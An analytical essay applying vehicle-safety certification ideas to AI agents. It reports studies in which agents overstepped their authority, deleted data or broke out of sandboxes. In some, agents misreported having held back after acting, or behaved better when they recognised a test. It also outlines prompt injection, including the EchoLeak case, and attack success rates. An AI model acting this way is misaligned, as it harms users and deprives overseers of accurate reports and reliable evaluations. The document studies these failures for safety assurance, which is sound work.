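*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse the other or ask about it. The two versions differ in a single detail of the request, the data or the tools. In one pair, a file's label gives its year as 2024, but in the second version the official register gives 2025. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random whether to act scores at most 25 per cent.

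The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 per cent. On average, models correctly acted on 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have completed, but correctly held back on only 59.1 per cent of the others. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when the evidence conflicted. They were no more careful when a task would change something than when it was only a request for information.

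Failures to hold back took several forms:

| What the agent did when it should have held back | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Refused or asked, without taking the critical action | 59.9% |
| Carried on as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| Took no critical action but did not explain why | 17.8% |
| Took the critical action, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The third outcome is like a stranded robotaxi, except that the user may not know that the task has stopped. The last outcome is the most dangerous. If an agent sends money but reports that it refused, the user has no reason to try to get the money back.

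Koopman and Widen's argument about missing features explains only some of these failures. In the tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74 per cent of failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. The models either missed its significance or continued anyway.

Developers have released stronger models since this test, but greater ability may not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues compared model generations and found that Claude and Gemini models became better at holding back, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

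Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask when they lack information. They removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks and let the agent question a simulated colleague. Four leading models completed 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts, but 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide what to ask.

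The fall is so steep partly because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. An agent that independently found each of four gaps 61 per cent of the time would find all four in about 14 per cent of attempts. Real tasks can also fail because of a single missed gap. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks while it worked, but only 11 per cent from the description alone. An agent that checks its limits only when it receives a request would therefore miss most of these problems. Trinh and colleagues also improved a smaller model's results by training it to ask better questions, so developers can probably reduce this weakness.

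Other tests check whether an agent stays within its authority. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 runs in which four coding products were given harmless requests across 500 scenarios. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing a file with the only copy of some important passwords, and a cautious agent would ask before deleting it. Three products with permissive settings took unauthorised actions in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The fourth, which asks before continuing, took unauthorised actions in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. The rate for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent across products, which is a strong reason to certify the whole agent and not just its model.

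In the paired scenarios, Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the request stated what it was allowed to touch, but did so in 17.1 per cent of runs when the request left this out. A related benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found unauthorised actions in 19.5 per cent of its runs. Both sets of scenarios deliberately include temptations, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

In real use, agents sometimes stop to ask. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of this. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1 per cent. These figures do not measure how often Claude should have asked but did not.

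### Stopping halfway through a task

Software has no momentum, so an agent can stop between any two actions, often without harm. For example, an author can return to a half-written draft later. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and stopping at that point leaves the user without a flight.

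Other tasks also have points where stopping is unsafe. If an agent stops halfway through a database migration, which moves records from one database to another, new orders may be in one database and old ones in the other. If it stops after sending a refund but before recording it, whoever takes over may send the refund again. If it stops replying during a negotiation by email, the user may lose the deal.

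Bensalem and colleagues propose that an agent outside its operational design domain (ODD) should restrict its plan, hand over to a person or enter a minimal risk condition. For software, what counts as a minimal risk condition depends on what the agent has already done and who is waiting for it.

Makers can reduce the number of dangerous stopping points by having the agent take reversible steps before irreversible ones. For example, it should reserve the new flight before cancelling the old one. Liu and colleagues sorted their tools into those that look up information, those that verify it and those that commit a change. Ordinary code could use the same labels to stop the agent from committing a change until the checks have succeeded.

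Engineers can also group related changes into a transaction, which either completes every step or undoes them all. This works well inside one database, but it can't undo an email that a landlord has read. The agent can only try to compensate, for example by withdrawing an offer and apologising.

### A minimal risk condition for the refund agent

The refund agent is in a minimal risk condition when:

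- it has both sent and recorded each payment it started, or done neither
- it cannot start another payment
- every unresolved email is in the staff queue, with a log of what the agent did
- each waiting customer knows when to expect a reply, and staff have enough time to send it by then.

Ordinary code can achieve the first three. It can give each refund a unique reference number so the payment company can reject duplicates. If the connection fails, the code can check whether that refund went through before doing anything else. The code should also write the log, since a model may report that it held back when it had acted.

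The shop has to plan for the last condition. After the product recall, two clerks would need about a week to clear 83 hours of work, so the automatic reply should not promise a next-day answer. A week's wait for 60 dollars is annoying but probably acceptable, whereas a robotaxi blocking an ambulance has to move immediately.

### A minimal risk condition for the general assistant

For the general assistant, a safe stopping state depends on the task:

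| Task | If the assistant stops at once | Minimal risk condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying photographs | Some photographs are in new folders | The same, with a list of moves that the user can reverse |
| Migrating a small shop's database | Some orders are missing from the database that the website uses | The old database is back in use with every order, or the new one is complete and tested |
| Booking a trip | The user has a hotel but no train | Both bookings are paid for, or neither is, or the user knows about the problem before free cancellation ends |
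| Negotiating the rent on a flat | The landlord is waiting for an answer | The landlord knows when the user will reply, and the user knows what the assistant has offered |

Stopping at once is enough only for the photographs. In the other cases, the assistant may have to act again just after recognising that it cannot handle the situation. The Cruise car was in that position when it pulled over with inaccurate information about what had happened. The final steps should therefore be simple and prepared in advance, such as a tested program that restores the old database or a standard message to the landlord, so that ordinary code can carry them out without relying on the model's understanding of the problem.

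An assistant's maker cannot prepare a safe stopping procedure for every task a user might set. It could instead require the assistant to identify a safe stopping point before each irreversible action and to ask the user if it cannot find one. But the assistant may misjudge the stopping point for the same reason it misjudged the task, so a certifier should give this rule less credit than a procedure tested for a specific use.

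Handover also requires a person who can respond in time. If a train reservation expires in 20 minutes and the user is asleep, they won't see a question on their phone before the deadline. The assistant could start a time-limited step only if the user has agreed to be available until it ends, and otherwise wait until morning. If a business employs people to take over from agents, a certifier would also need to check those employees' training and workload. Senator Markey (2026) found that even robotaxi companies' standards for remote operators vary widely.

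## How much evidence is enough before and after release

A maker needs to know how much a run of successful tests proves before relying on it. The shop could interrupt its refund agent in the middle of 100 payments and find that it stopped safely every time, but an agent that fails about once in 34 interruptions would still have a 5 per cent chance of doing the same.

### What a run without failures proves

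Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and no trial affects another. The probability that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set this probability to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a perfect record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. The bound p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n. The agent may be much safer than the bound, but the record alone doesn't show it. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

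Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving fleet's death rate was no higher, its maker would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

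Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, recommends testing for 3 to 10 times the distance over which one mishap would be acceptable. If a maker accepts one critical mishap per 100 million miles, the upper end of that range is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

To show that an agent destroys a user's data less than once in a million tasks, the maker needs three million tasks without such a failure. If a failure occurs and the maker changes the agent to prevent it, the count should start again, because the earlier successes belong to a different version.

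The refund agent's limit of 1 per cent wrong payments is much easier to support. If staff recheck 300 decisions and find no wrong payment, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 per cent. Showing that the agent sends an order history to the wrong person in fewer than one in 10,000 requests would take 30,000 requests without such an error, which is 30 months of the shop's email.

### Many rare hazards

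Testing also reveals failures that the maker can fix. How much safer this makes the system depends on whether a few hazards cause most of the failures. Koopman compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles:

| | Car with a few kinds of surprise | Car with many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
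| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | All of them, about 10 times each | About 1 per cent |
| Surprises after fixing every kind seen | Almost none, with luck | Once in 1.01 million miles |

The second car has a heavy-tail problem, in which each hazard is almost negligible but there are so many that together they cause most of the risk.

Suppose an agent has 100,000 hazards that each occur once in a billion tasks, so that together they occur once in 10,000 tasks. A test of a million tasks would produce about 100 failures, nearly all with different causes. That would be enough to measure the total failure rate to within about 20 per cent, but fixing those 100 hazards would remove only 0.1 per cent of the risk, and the agent would still fail once in about 10,010 tasks.

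Hazards can arise from combinations of familiar objects. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person touching the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then proceed when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. The refund agent faces a similar problem, because the words "please refund this" may be a customer's own request or part of an old message that the customer has quoted.

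Fixing a known hazard can also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He says the industry will probably not solve the heavy-tail training problem in the foreseeable future, and notes that companies already use remote staff to handle situations the cars can't.

Nobody knows how heavy the tail of rare failures is for software agents. However, an agent's developer can make some failures reversible, while a carmaker cannot undo a collision. Thousands of misunderstandings may all end in the same delete command, and a guard that keeps a copy of every deleted file would make nearly all of those deletions recoverable, including ones that no tester had foreseen.

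### Testing where failures are likely

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* warns that ordinary random testing may use almost all of its tests on safe cases and find too few failures to estimate their probability. The alternative is to concentrate tests on dangerous cases and then correct the estimate for how rare those cases are in normal use.

Suppose the general assistant can destroy data only when a user asks it to tidy or reorganise files, and such requests make up 1 per cent of its tasks. If the maker tests 30,000 of these requests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 10,000 for those requests and one in a million across all tasks. Reaching the same bound by testing the full range of tasks would take three million tests.

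This saving depends on the other 99 per cent of tasks being harmless. If the assistant sometimes deletes a folder during one of them to make room for a download, the calculation leaves out that risk. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2019) proves that nobody can reliably estimate the total probability of unseen outcomes to within a given percentage of its true value without assumptions about how outcomes are distributed.

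### Safety performance indicators

Koopman and Widen read ISO 21448 as presuming that engineers can make the remaining risk reasonable before release. If that risk comes from a heavy tail of rare scenarios, finding more of them barely changes it, so the maker's argument would depend on its estimate of what remains. UL 4600 covers total risk and allows more uncertainty at release, but the maker is expected to keep checking the safety case in operation with safety performance indicators.

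Each safety performance indicator connects a measurement to a claim and sets a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the maker has reason to think the claim is false, even if nobody has suffered a loss yet. The refund agent's average reply time, for instance, counts as an indicator only if a claim in the safety case depends on it.

The shop might use these three, with invented thresholds:

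| Claim | Measurement | The shop reopens the claim if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly pays no more than 1 per cent of requests | Staff recheck 300 randomly chosen decisions a month | They find seven or more wrong payments |
| The model almost never tries to email anyone except the buyer | The code logs each email it blocks because of the address | It blocks more than two in a month |
| Customers' requests resemble those in the tests | The shop counts the emails that fall outside the agent's operational design domain (ODD), which were 15 per cent of the test emails | The share exceeds 25 per cent for a week |

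The threshold for wrong payments has to allow for chance. If the true rate is exactly 1 per cent, staff should find about three wrong payments in a monthly sample of 300, but they will reach the threshold of seven in about 3 per cent of months. If the rate doubles, they will reach it in only about four months out of ten. With a larger sample, staff would detect the change sooner but spend more time checking payments.

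The blocked emails give a warning before any loss occurs. The code has protected the customer each time, but the attempts show that the model is less reliable than the shop believed. The share of unusual emails measures changes outside the agent. If the shop starts selling in France, this share could rise even if the agent makes no more mistakes.

The general assistant's maker could count how often users restore files that the assistant deleted. This would reveal many unwanted deletions across all kinds of tasks, without the maker having to understand each one. It would miss deletions that users never notice.

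### Waymo's driverless miles

Vehicle makers now have far more operating evidence than they had when RAND made its calculation. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
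|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require and human drivers' crashes from police records. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

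*Rise of the machines*, an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found a large reduction. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers. The judgements are subjective, but the method avoids estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

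The results vary more within cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 35 per cent reduction in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses cover different years and types of crash, but the choice of human drivers for comparison probably matters too. Waymo adjusts its comparison to the streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that the human crash rate is hard to measure and that companies have an incentive to choose a favourable one.

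Another criticism is that many of the cars were empty, which left fewer people to injure. In the IIHS comparison, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not its car is occupied, and its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

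The human average also includes people who drive dangerously. According to Koopman (2023), alcohol was a factor in 28 per cent of fatal crashes and speed in 26 per cent. A car can therefore have fewer crashes than the average driver and still do worse than a sober, attentive one. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

The evidence on deaths is weaker still. Waymo has driven almost as far as RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths and compares the fleet with a national average that includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a statistically significant conclusion about fatal crashes. Its comparison also doesn't cover freeway driving, which California stopped in November, or robotaxis that block fire engines without hitting anything.

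These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same city streets. Whether the cars are safe enough is a separate question, which Waymo leaves to its safety case. The federal government has not settled that question either. According to a planned rule in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, there is no uniform way to assess the safety of automated vehicles. The government proposes to find measures that could predict and track it.

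### What agents lack

#### A unit like the mile

A mile is the same length for every company, but a software agent's "task" can be almost any size. If a user asks the general assistant to answer 40 emails and it sends one to the wrong person, one developer could report one failure in one task, while another could report one failure in 40 tasks.

Even when measuring by miles, researchers have to count crashes consistently. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo points out that using one rate for one group of drivers and the other rate for a second group would make one group look twice as dangerous, even if both were equally safe.

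A request is a reasonable unit for the refund agent. For the general assistant, a certifier could count irreversible actions by type and report wrong payments per 1,000 payments and unwanted deletions per 1,000 deletions. This would prevent developers from improving their figures by dividing tasks into smaller ones. The certifier would also need to record severity, because otherwise losing a shopping list would count the same as losing a dissertation.

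#### Independent trials

The rule of three assumes that each trial adds new information. A developer could run 3,000 different tasks 1,000 times each and claim three million trials. But if success depends mainly on the task, the repetitions add little, and the results support a bound closer to one in 1,000 than one in a million.

Cars that share software also share weaknesses, but traffic and weather vary on their own. A developer of software agents has to create that variety in its tests. Agents' failures in use can also share a cause. If a popular website redesigns its payment page, the change may mislead thousands of copies of an assistant on the same afternoon.

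#### A stable system

Koopman warns that every change to the software or the roads potentially invalidates earlier driving experience. Waymo combines crashes from all its software versions because separating the data by version would leave too few miles for reliable comparisons. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown.

The same approach could be badly misleading for agents. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. Combining equal numbers of trials from the two models would give a rate of about 21 per cent, which would be inaccurate for both.

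The newer model did better, although part of the improvement could be because it was more likely to treat the scenario as a test. A later update could also make the behaviour worse. These rates come from an artificial test and don't predict how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, but a twelvefold difference between related models is a strong reason to run new tests before applying evidence from one model to another. The shop may never collect enough evidence about rare failures from use alone. It would need 30 months of email to support its claim about leaked order histories, and would probably change models several times in that period.

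#### Mandatory reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Few laws require reports of AI incidents, and those that do mainly cover the most serious harms. None appears to require a company to report that its agent paid the wrong customer or deleted a small firm's records.

Experience with cars shows that failure reports are not enough. As IIHS explains, companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so researchers can calculate its crash rate but not those of its competitors. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions has the same gap, because it omits the number of runs the company examined. A reporting rule for agents should require the number of actions as well as the number of failures.

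The reports also need a common format. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records, which described only 977 separate incidents. They had to read the descriptions one by one, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Cheap tests and complete logs

Developers can test agents much faster than cars. Suppose a test task takes two minutes and costs 10 cents. A developer running 1,000 copies at once could finish three million tasks in about four days, for 300,000 dollars. The hypothetical fleet of 100 cars in RAND's analysis would have needed more than a decade to drive 275 million miles. The developer could also repeat the tests on a new version, which partly makes up for the fact that agents keep changing.

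Judging the results can take more work than producing them. Reviewing three million tasks at one minute each would take a person 50,000 hours. Mass testing therefore works best for failures that ordinary code can recognise. In a file management test, for example, code can check whether every file that should have been kept is still there. Judging whether an assistant wrote a tactful letter to a landlord is much harder to automate.

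Complete logs of every tool an agent used and every result it received also help, because a developer can replay the task to find out where it went wrong. The shop could also run a new model on last year's 12,000 requests without sending any payments, and have staff review only the decisions that changed. But old requests won't show how the model handles a new kind of fraud.

Logs can also show danger building up before a failure. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes each moment of an agent's work with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household agent is in the kitchen. It uses past runs to estimate how often each situation leads to each of the others. A monitor then calculates the probability that the current run will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls too low. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced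 unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, while the agent completed about 80 per cent as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 94 per cent, but it completed fewer tasks than when prompted to reconsider.

Somebody must first define the unsafe situations. The shop could define them with facts such as "payment sent" and "payment recorded". The maker of the general assistant could define them for deletions and payments, but not for every way a message might harm someone.

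### Trustworthy simulation

Mass testing requires a simulated environment, because agents shouldn't be tested on real bank accounts. But simulations can produce misleading results, for example if a driving simulator's rain doesn't affect a simulated camera as real rain affects a real one. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes ISO/PAS 34506, which ISO published in November 2026 for judging whether virtual tests are trustworthy. The standard supports a new United Nations regulation that requires carmakers to show that their test environments are credible.

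The standard qualifies a simulation's performance, the process used to develop it, and the way testers use it. Its principles are meant to extend to ships and aircraft, and are also a useful starting point for software agents.

The shop could check performance by giving the agent the same 500 requests in the simulation and in its real systems, with payments held back, and comparing the agent's actions. The simulation should also reproduce failures, such as when a payment company accepts a refund but loses the connection before confirming it. If the simulated payment system always responds correctly, the tests won't show whether the agent sends refunds twice.

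The developers should record where the simulated customers came from. Emails written by a language model may be clearer and more polite than real ones, which would make the agent look better than it is. The developers should also update the simulation when the real systems change.

The rules for use should state which claims the results can support. A good simulation of the payment system could support a claim about duplicate refunds, but it couldn't show how many customers will falsely report broken lamps. For the general assistant, a maker could build accurate copies of three ticket sites and test train bookings on them. The maker couldn't copy the whole web, so success on those sites would be little evidence of how the assistant performs on other tasks.

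A standard for agents would need stricter rules on isolation than one for cars. A simulated car crash injures nobody, but an agent with an unintended internet connection can act on real systems during a test. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this when it sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The simulation should also give the agent as few signs as possible that it is being tested, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

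## Misuse, attack and agents that recognise a test

The shop can accurately simulate its payment system, but not a fraudster who studies the refund agent and keeps changing tactics. Its tests are also reliable only if the agent treats simulated customers as it would treat real ones.

### Misuse, abuse and attack

ISO 21448 defines misuse as use in a way the maker or service provider did not intend. Misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it follows from predictable human behaviour, such as trusting a system too much. Direct misuse can set off hazardous behaviour by itself, so engineers treat it as a possible triggering condition. Indirect misuse makes the harm more severe or leaves people less able to avert it.

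The standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse. It also excludes attacks on the vehicle's security.

| | Car | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse | A driver switches on a motorway function in a town | A user asks a train-booking assistant to fill in a visa form |
| Indirect misuse | A driver who should be watching the road reads a newspaper | A user approves the assistant's drafts without reading them |
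| Feature abuse | A driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand | A user writes a script that clicks "approve" |
| Attack | A stranger breaks into the car's software | A stranger hides instructions to the assistant in a web page |

Misuse and abuse differ in intent, which an agent's records may not show. A customer who drops a lamp and writes that it "must have broken in the post" could be lying or guessing. UL 4600 avoids part of this problem by covering foreseeable abuse as well as misuse.

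### Where the vehicle standards leave security

UL 4600 requires a security plan and includes some prompts on threats specific to autonomous vehicles, but leaves other details of information security out of scope. Physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, are in scope.

Vehicle makers get most of their detailed guidance on attacks from ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 cybersecurity standard. Engineers who follow it list what an attacker might want to compromise and rate the possible damage to safety, money, operation and privacy. They can rate how feasible each attack is from the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would take, without having to estimate how often attacks will happen.

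This division of labour works fairly well for cars because rain affects the sensors, while a hacker generally has to break into the software. A defaced stop sign is an exception, because it reaches the software through the camera like any other sign.

### Instructions in an agent's working material

Software agents routinely face the kind of manipulated input that a defaced road sign presents to a self-driving car. A refund agent reads messages from strangers, any of whom may write instructions to the agent instead of describing the item. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the indirect form, in which the instructions arrive in a document or web page, blurs the boundary between data and instructions. Such an attack may only make a chatbot produce misleading text, but it can lead an agent with tools to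 take an unauthorised action.

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and documents. An attacker could have exposed sensitive data by sending a specially written email, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft has since fixed the weakness.

Prompt injection falls under both safety and security standards. The model's inability to separate its user's instructions from other text is a functional insufficiency, which belongs in an ISO 21448 analysis, while an attacker's use of that weakness belongs in a security analysis. If separate teams did the two analyses, each could reasonably expect the other to deal with an email containing malicious instructions.

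The opponent also chooses the triggering condition. Suppose the refund agent mishandles a wording that occurs by chance in one email in a million. At 1,000 emails a month, the shop would expect to see it about once in 83 years. A fraudster who discovers the wording can use it repeatedly and share it with others. The one-in-a-million estimate was correct for honest customers, but it puts no upper limit on how often an opponent will succeed.

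### How often attacks succeed

Developers now measure resistance to attack by attacking their own models. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attacks failed in a restricted programming environment, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through windows and buttons, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

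A certifier could not have calculated the success rate after 200 attempts from the 17.8 per cent rate for a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have succeeded within ten attempts about 86 per cent of the time. The rate after 200 attempts was lower than that, which suggests that some situations were much harder to attack than others.

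Later models did far better. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, single attack attempts on a computer interface succeeded 0.43 per cent of the time. On a separate benchmark, attackers succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 4.8 per cent with 100. Anthropic then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external benchmark of indirect attacks.

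These improvements are large, but a fraudster can easily send 100 emails. A certificate should therefore state the attack success rate after a fixed number of attempts, measured on the whole agent with its actual tools. That rate still covers only the attacks the testers tried, and a real attacker can study the defences and invent new ones.

### Adding opponents to a hazard analysis

Safety engineers can reply that they already know how to account for attackers. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which aims to protect a system's surroundings from the system, from security, which aims to protect the system from hostile surroundings. A prompt injection involves both kinds of harm, because a stranger's text changes the agent's behaviour and the agent then harms somebody.

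Khlaaf therefore treats a threat as a possible type of hazard and places threat analysis inside a wider safety assessment, an approach engineers call security-informed safety. Khlaaf objects to using threat analysis alone because it is designed to protect the system rather than the people the system might harm. Some popular methods of scoring threats also produce subjective results.

In a combined analysis, the shop using the refund agent would start with a loss, such as a refund it did not owe, and list the possible causes, including a gap in the refund policy, a misread order and a hostile email. A limit in ordinary code restricts the damage from all three. Only the estimate of likelihood has to change for the hostile email, because the shop can assume that the attack succeeds and calculate what it would cost.

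This calculation shows a weakness in the shop's safety case. The daily limit of 4,000 dollars was meant for accidents that staff would notice the next morning. A fraudster who tricked the agent into refunding one 150-dollar order a day, and kept the goods, would never reach the limit but would take about 4,500 dollars a month, more than twice the monthly loss the shop accepts. The shop could add a limit on refunds per customer, which would force the fraudster to keep opening new accounts.

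The feasibility ratings in ISO/SAE 21434 need to be adapted more. Writing an email takes little time and no special equipment, so nearly every prompt injection would receive the highest feasibility rating. A certifier could instead base the rating on how many attempts an experienced attacker needs, which would at least distinguish agents that are easy to attack from those that are harder to attack.

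Some established hazard analysis methods are also poorly suited to systems that face an adversary. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for methods to analyse coding agents inside an AI company. They decided against HAZOP, in which engineers examine each stage of a process for departures from its design, because it assumes clear design intent rather than an adversary. One method they chose was Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and examine how each control action could become unsafe.

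They found that a correct intervention can fail because it comes too late. If the shop's staff check the accounts each morning, an attacker has all night to act. For the general assistant, even a few seconds may be too long, because nobody can take back private files once a stranger has downloaded them.

A certifier should also test how the organisation responds to an attack. In security, a "red team" stages an attack to see whether an organisation detects it and reacts. Khlaaf points out that AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which is closer to stress testing. The attack rates above measure how well models resist attacks, but they don't show whether anyone at the shop would notice a successful one.

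The general assistant remains harder to protect because it can read strangers' text, open private files and send messages in one task. Its maker could remove its access to files and email whenever it opens an unfamiliar website. But a user who wants it to compare online insurance offers with an existing policy, and then email the cheapest company, needs all three abilities together.

### Whether an agent behaves in tests as it does in use

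An assessor who tests a car's brakes on a track assumes that they will work the same way on a similar road. UL 4600 covers simulations that misrepresent the vehicle's surroundings. The vehicle standards have not had to state the further assumption that the system will behave the same way even if it recognises that it is being tested.

That premise is now doubtful for AI models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes recent results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the findings by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96 per cent of the runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

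Other developers' models also recognise tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models recognised tests and adjusted their behaviour. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent on the laboratory's measure of test awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had scored near zero a few months earlier.

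Recognition matters for certification only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose an agent believes it is in a test in a share q of test runs. It fails at rate a when it believes this and at rate b when it does not. The tester will measure:

q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose an agent suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs (q), and fails 1 per cent of the time when it suspects one (a) and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't (b). Its measured failure rate is about 1.4 per cent. If it never suspected a test in ordinary use, it would fail 10 per cent of the time there, about seven times the measured rate. If it suspected a test in half of its real tasks, it would fail in 5.5 per cent of them. If a and b were equal, its suspicions would not affect its failure rate.

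The 96 per cent finding does not provide these numbers. A model can suspect that it is being tested without concluding that it is, and a certifier would also need to know how often the same model suspects this during real work.

### Evidence that awareness changes behaviour

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that tried to measure the difference directly, using a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. This sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 per cent to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

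The result, which peralice calls very tentative, comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work. It also measures the effect of announcing a test, not of a model's own suspicion. But a tester who used only the announced version would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating in the other version by a factor of nearly five.

Anthropic had investigators use tools that examine a model's internal activity, and a judge scored how strongly that activity connected awareness of a test to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed such a connection, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The essay criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed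 as a limitation that test awareness might be more common than the company believes.

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, AISI (2026) found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 exceeded the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

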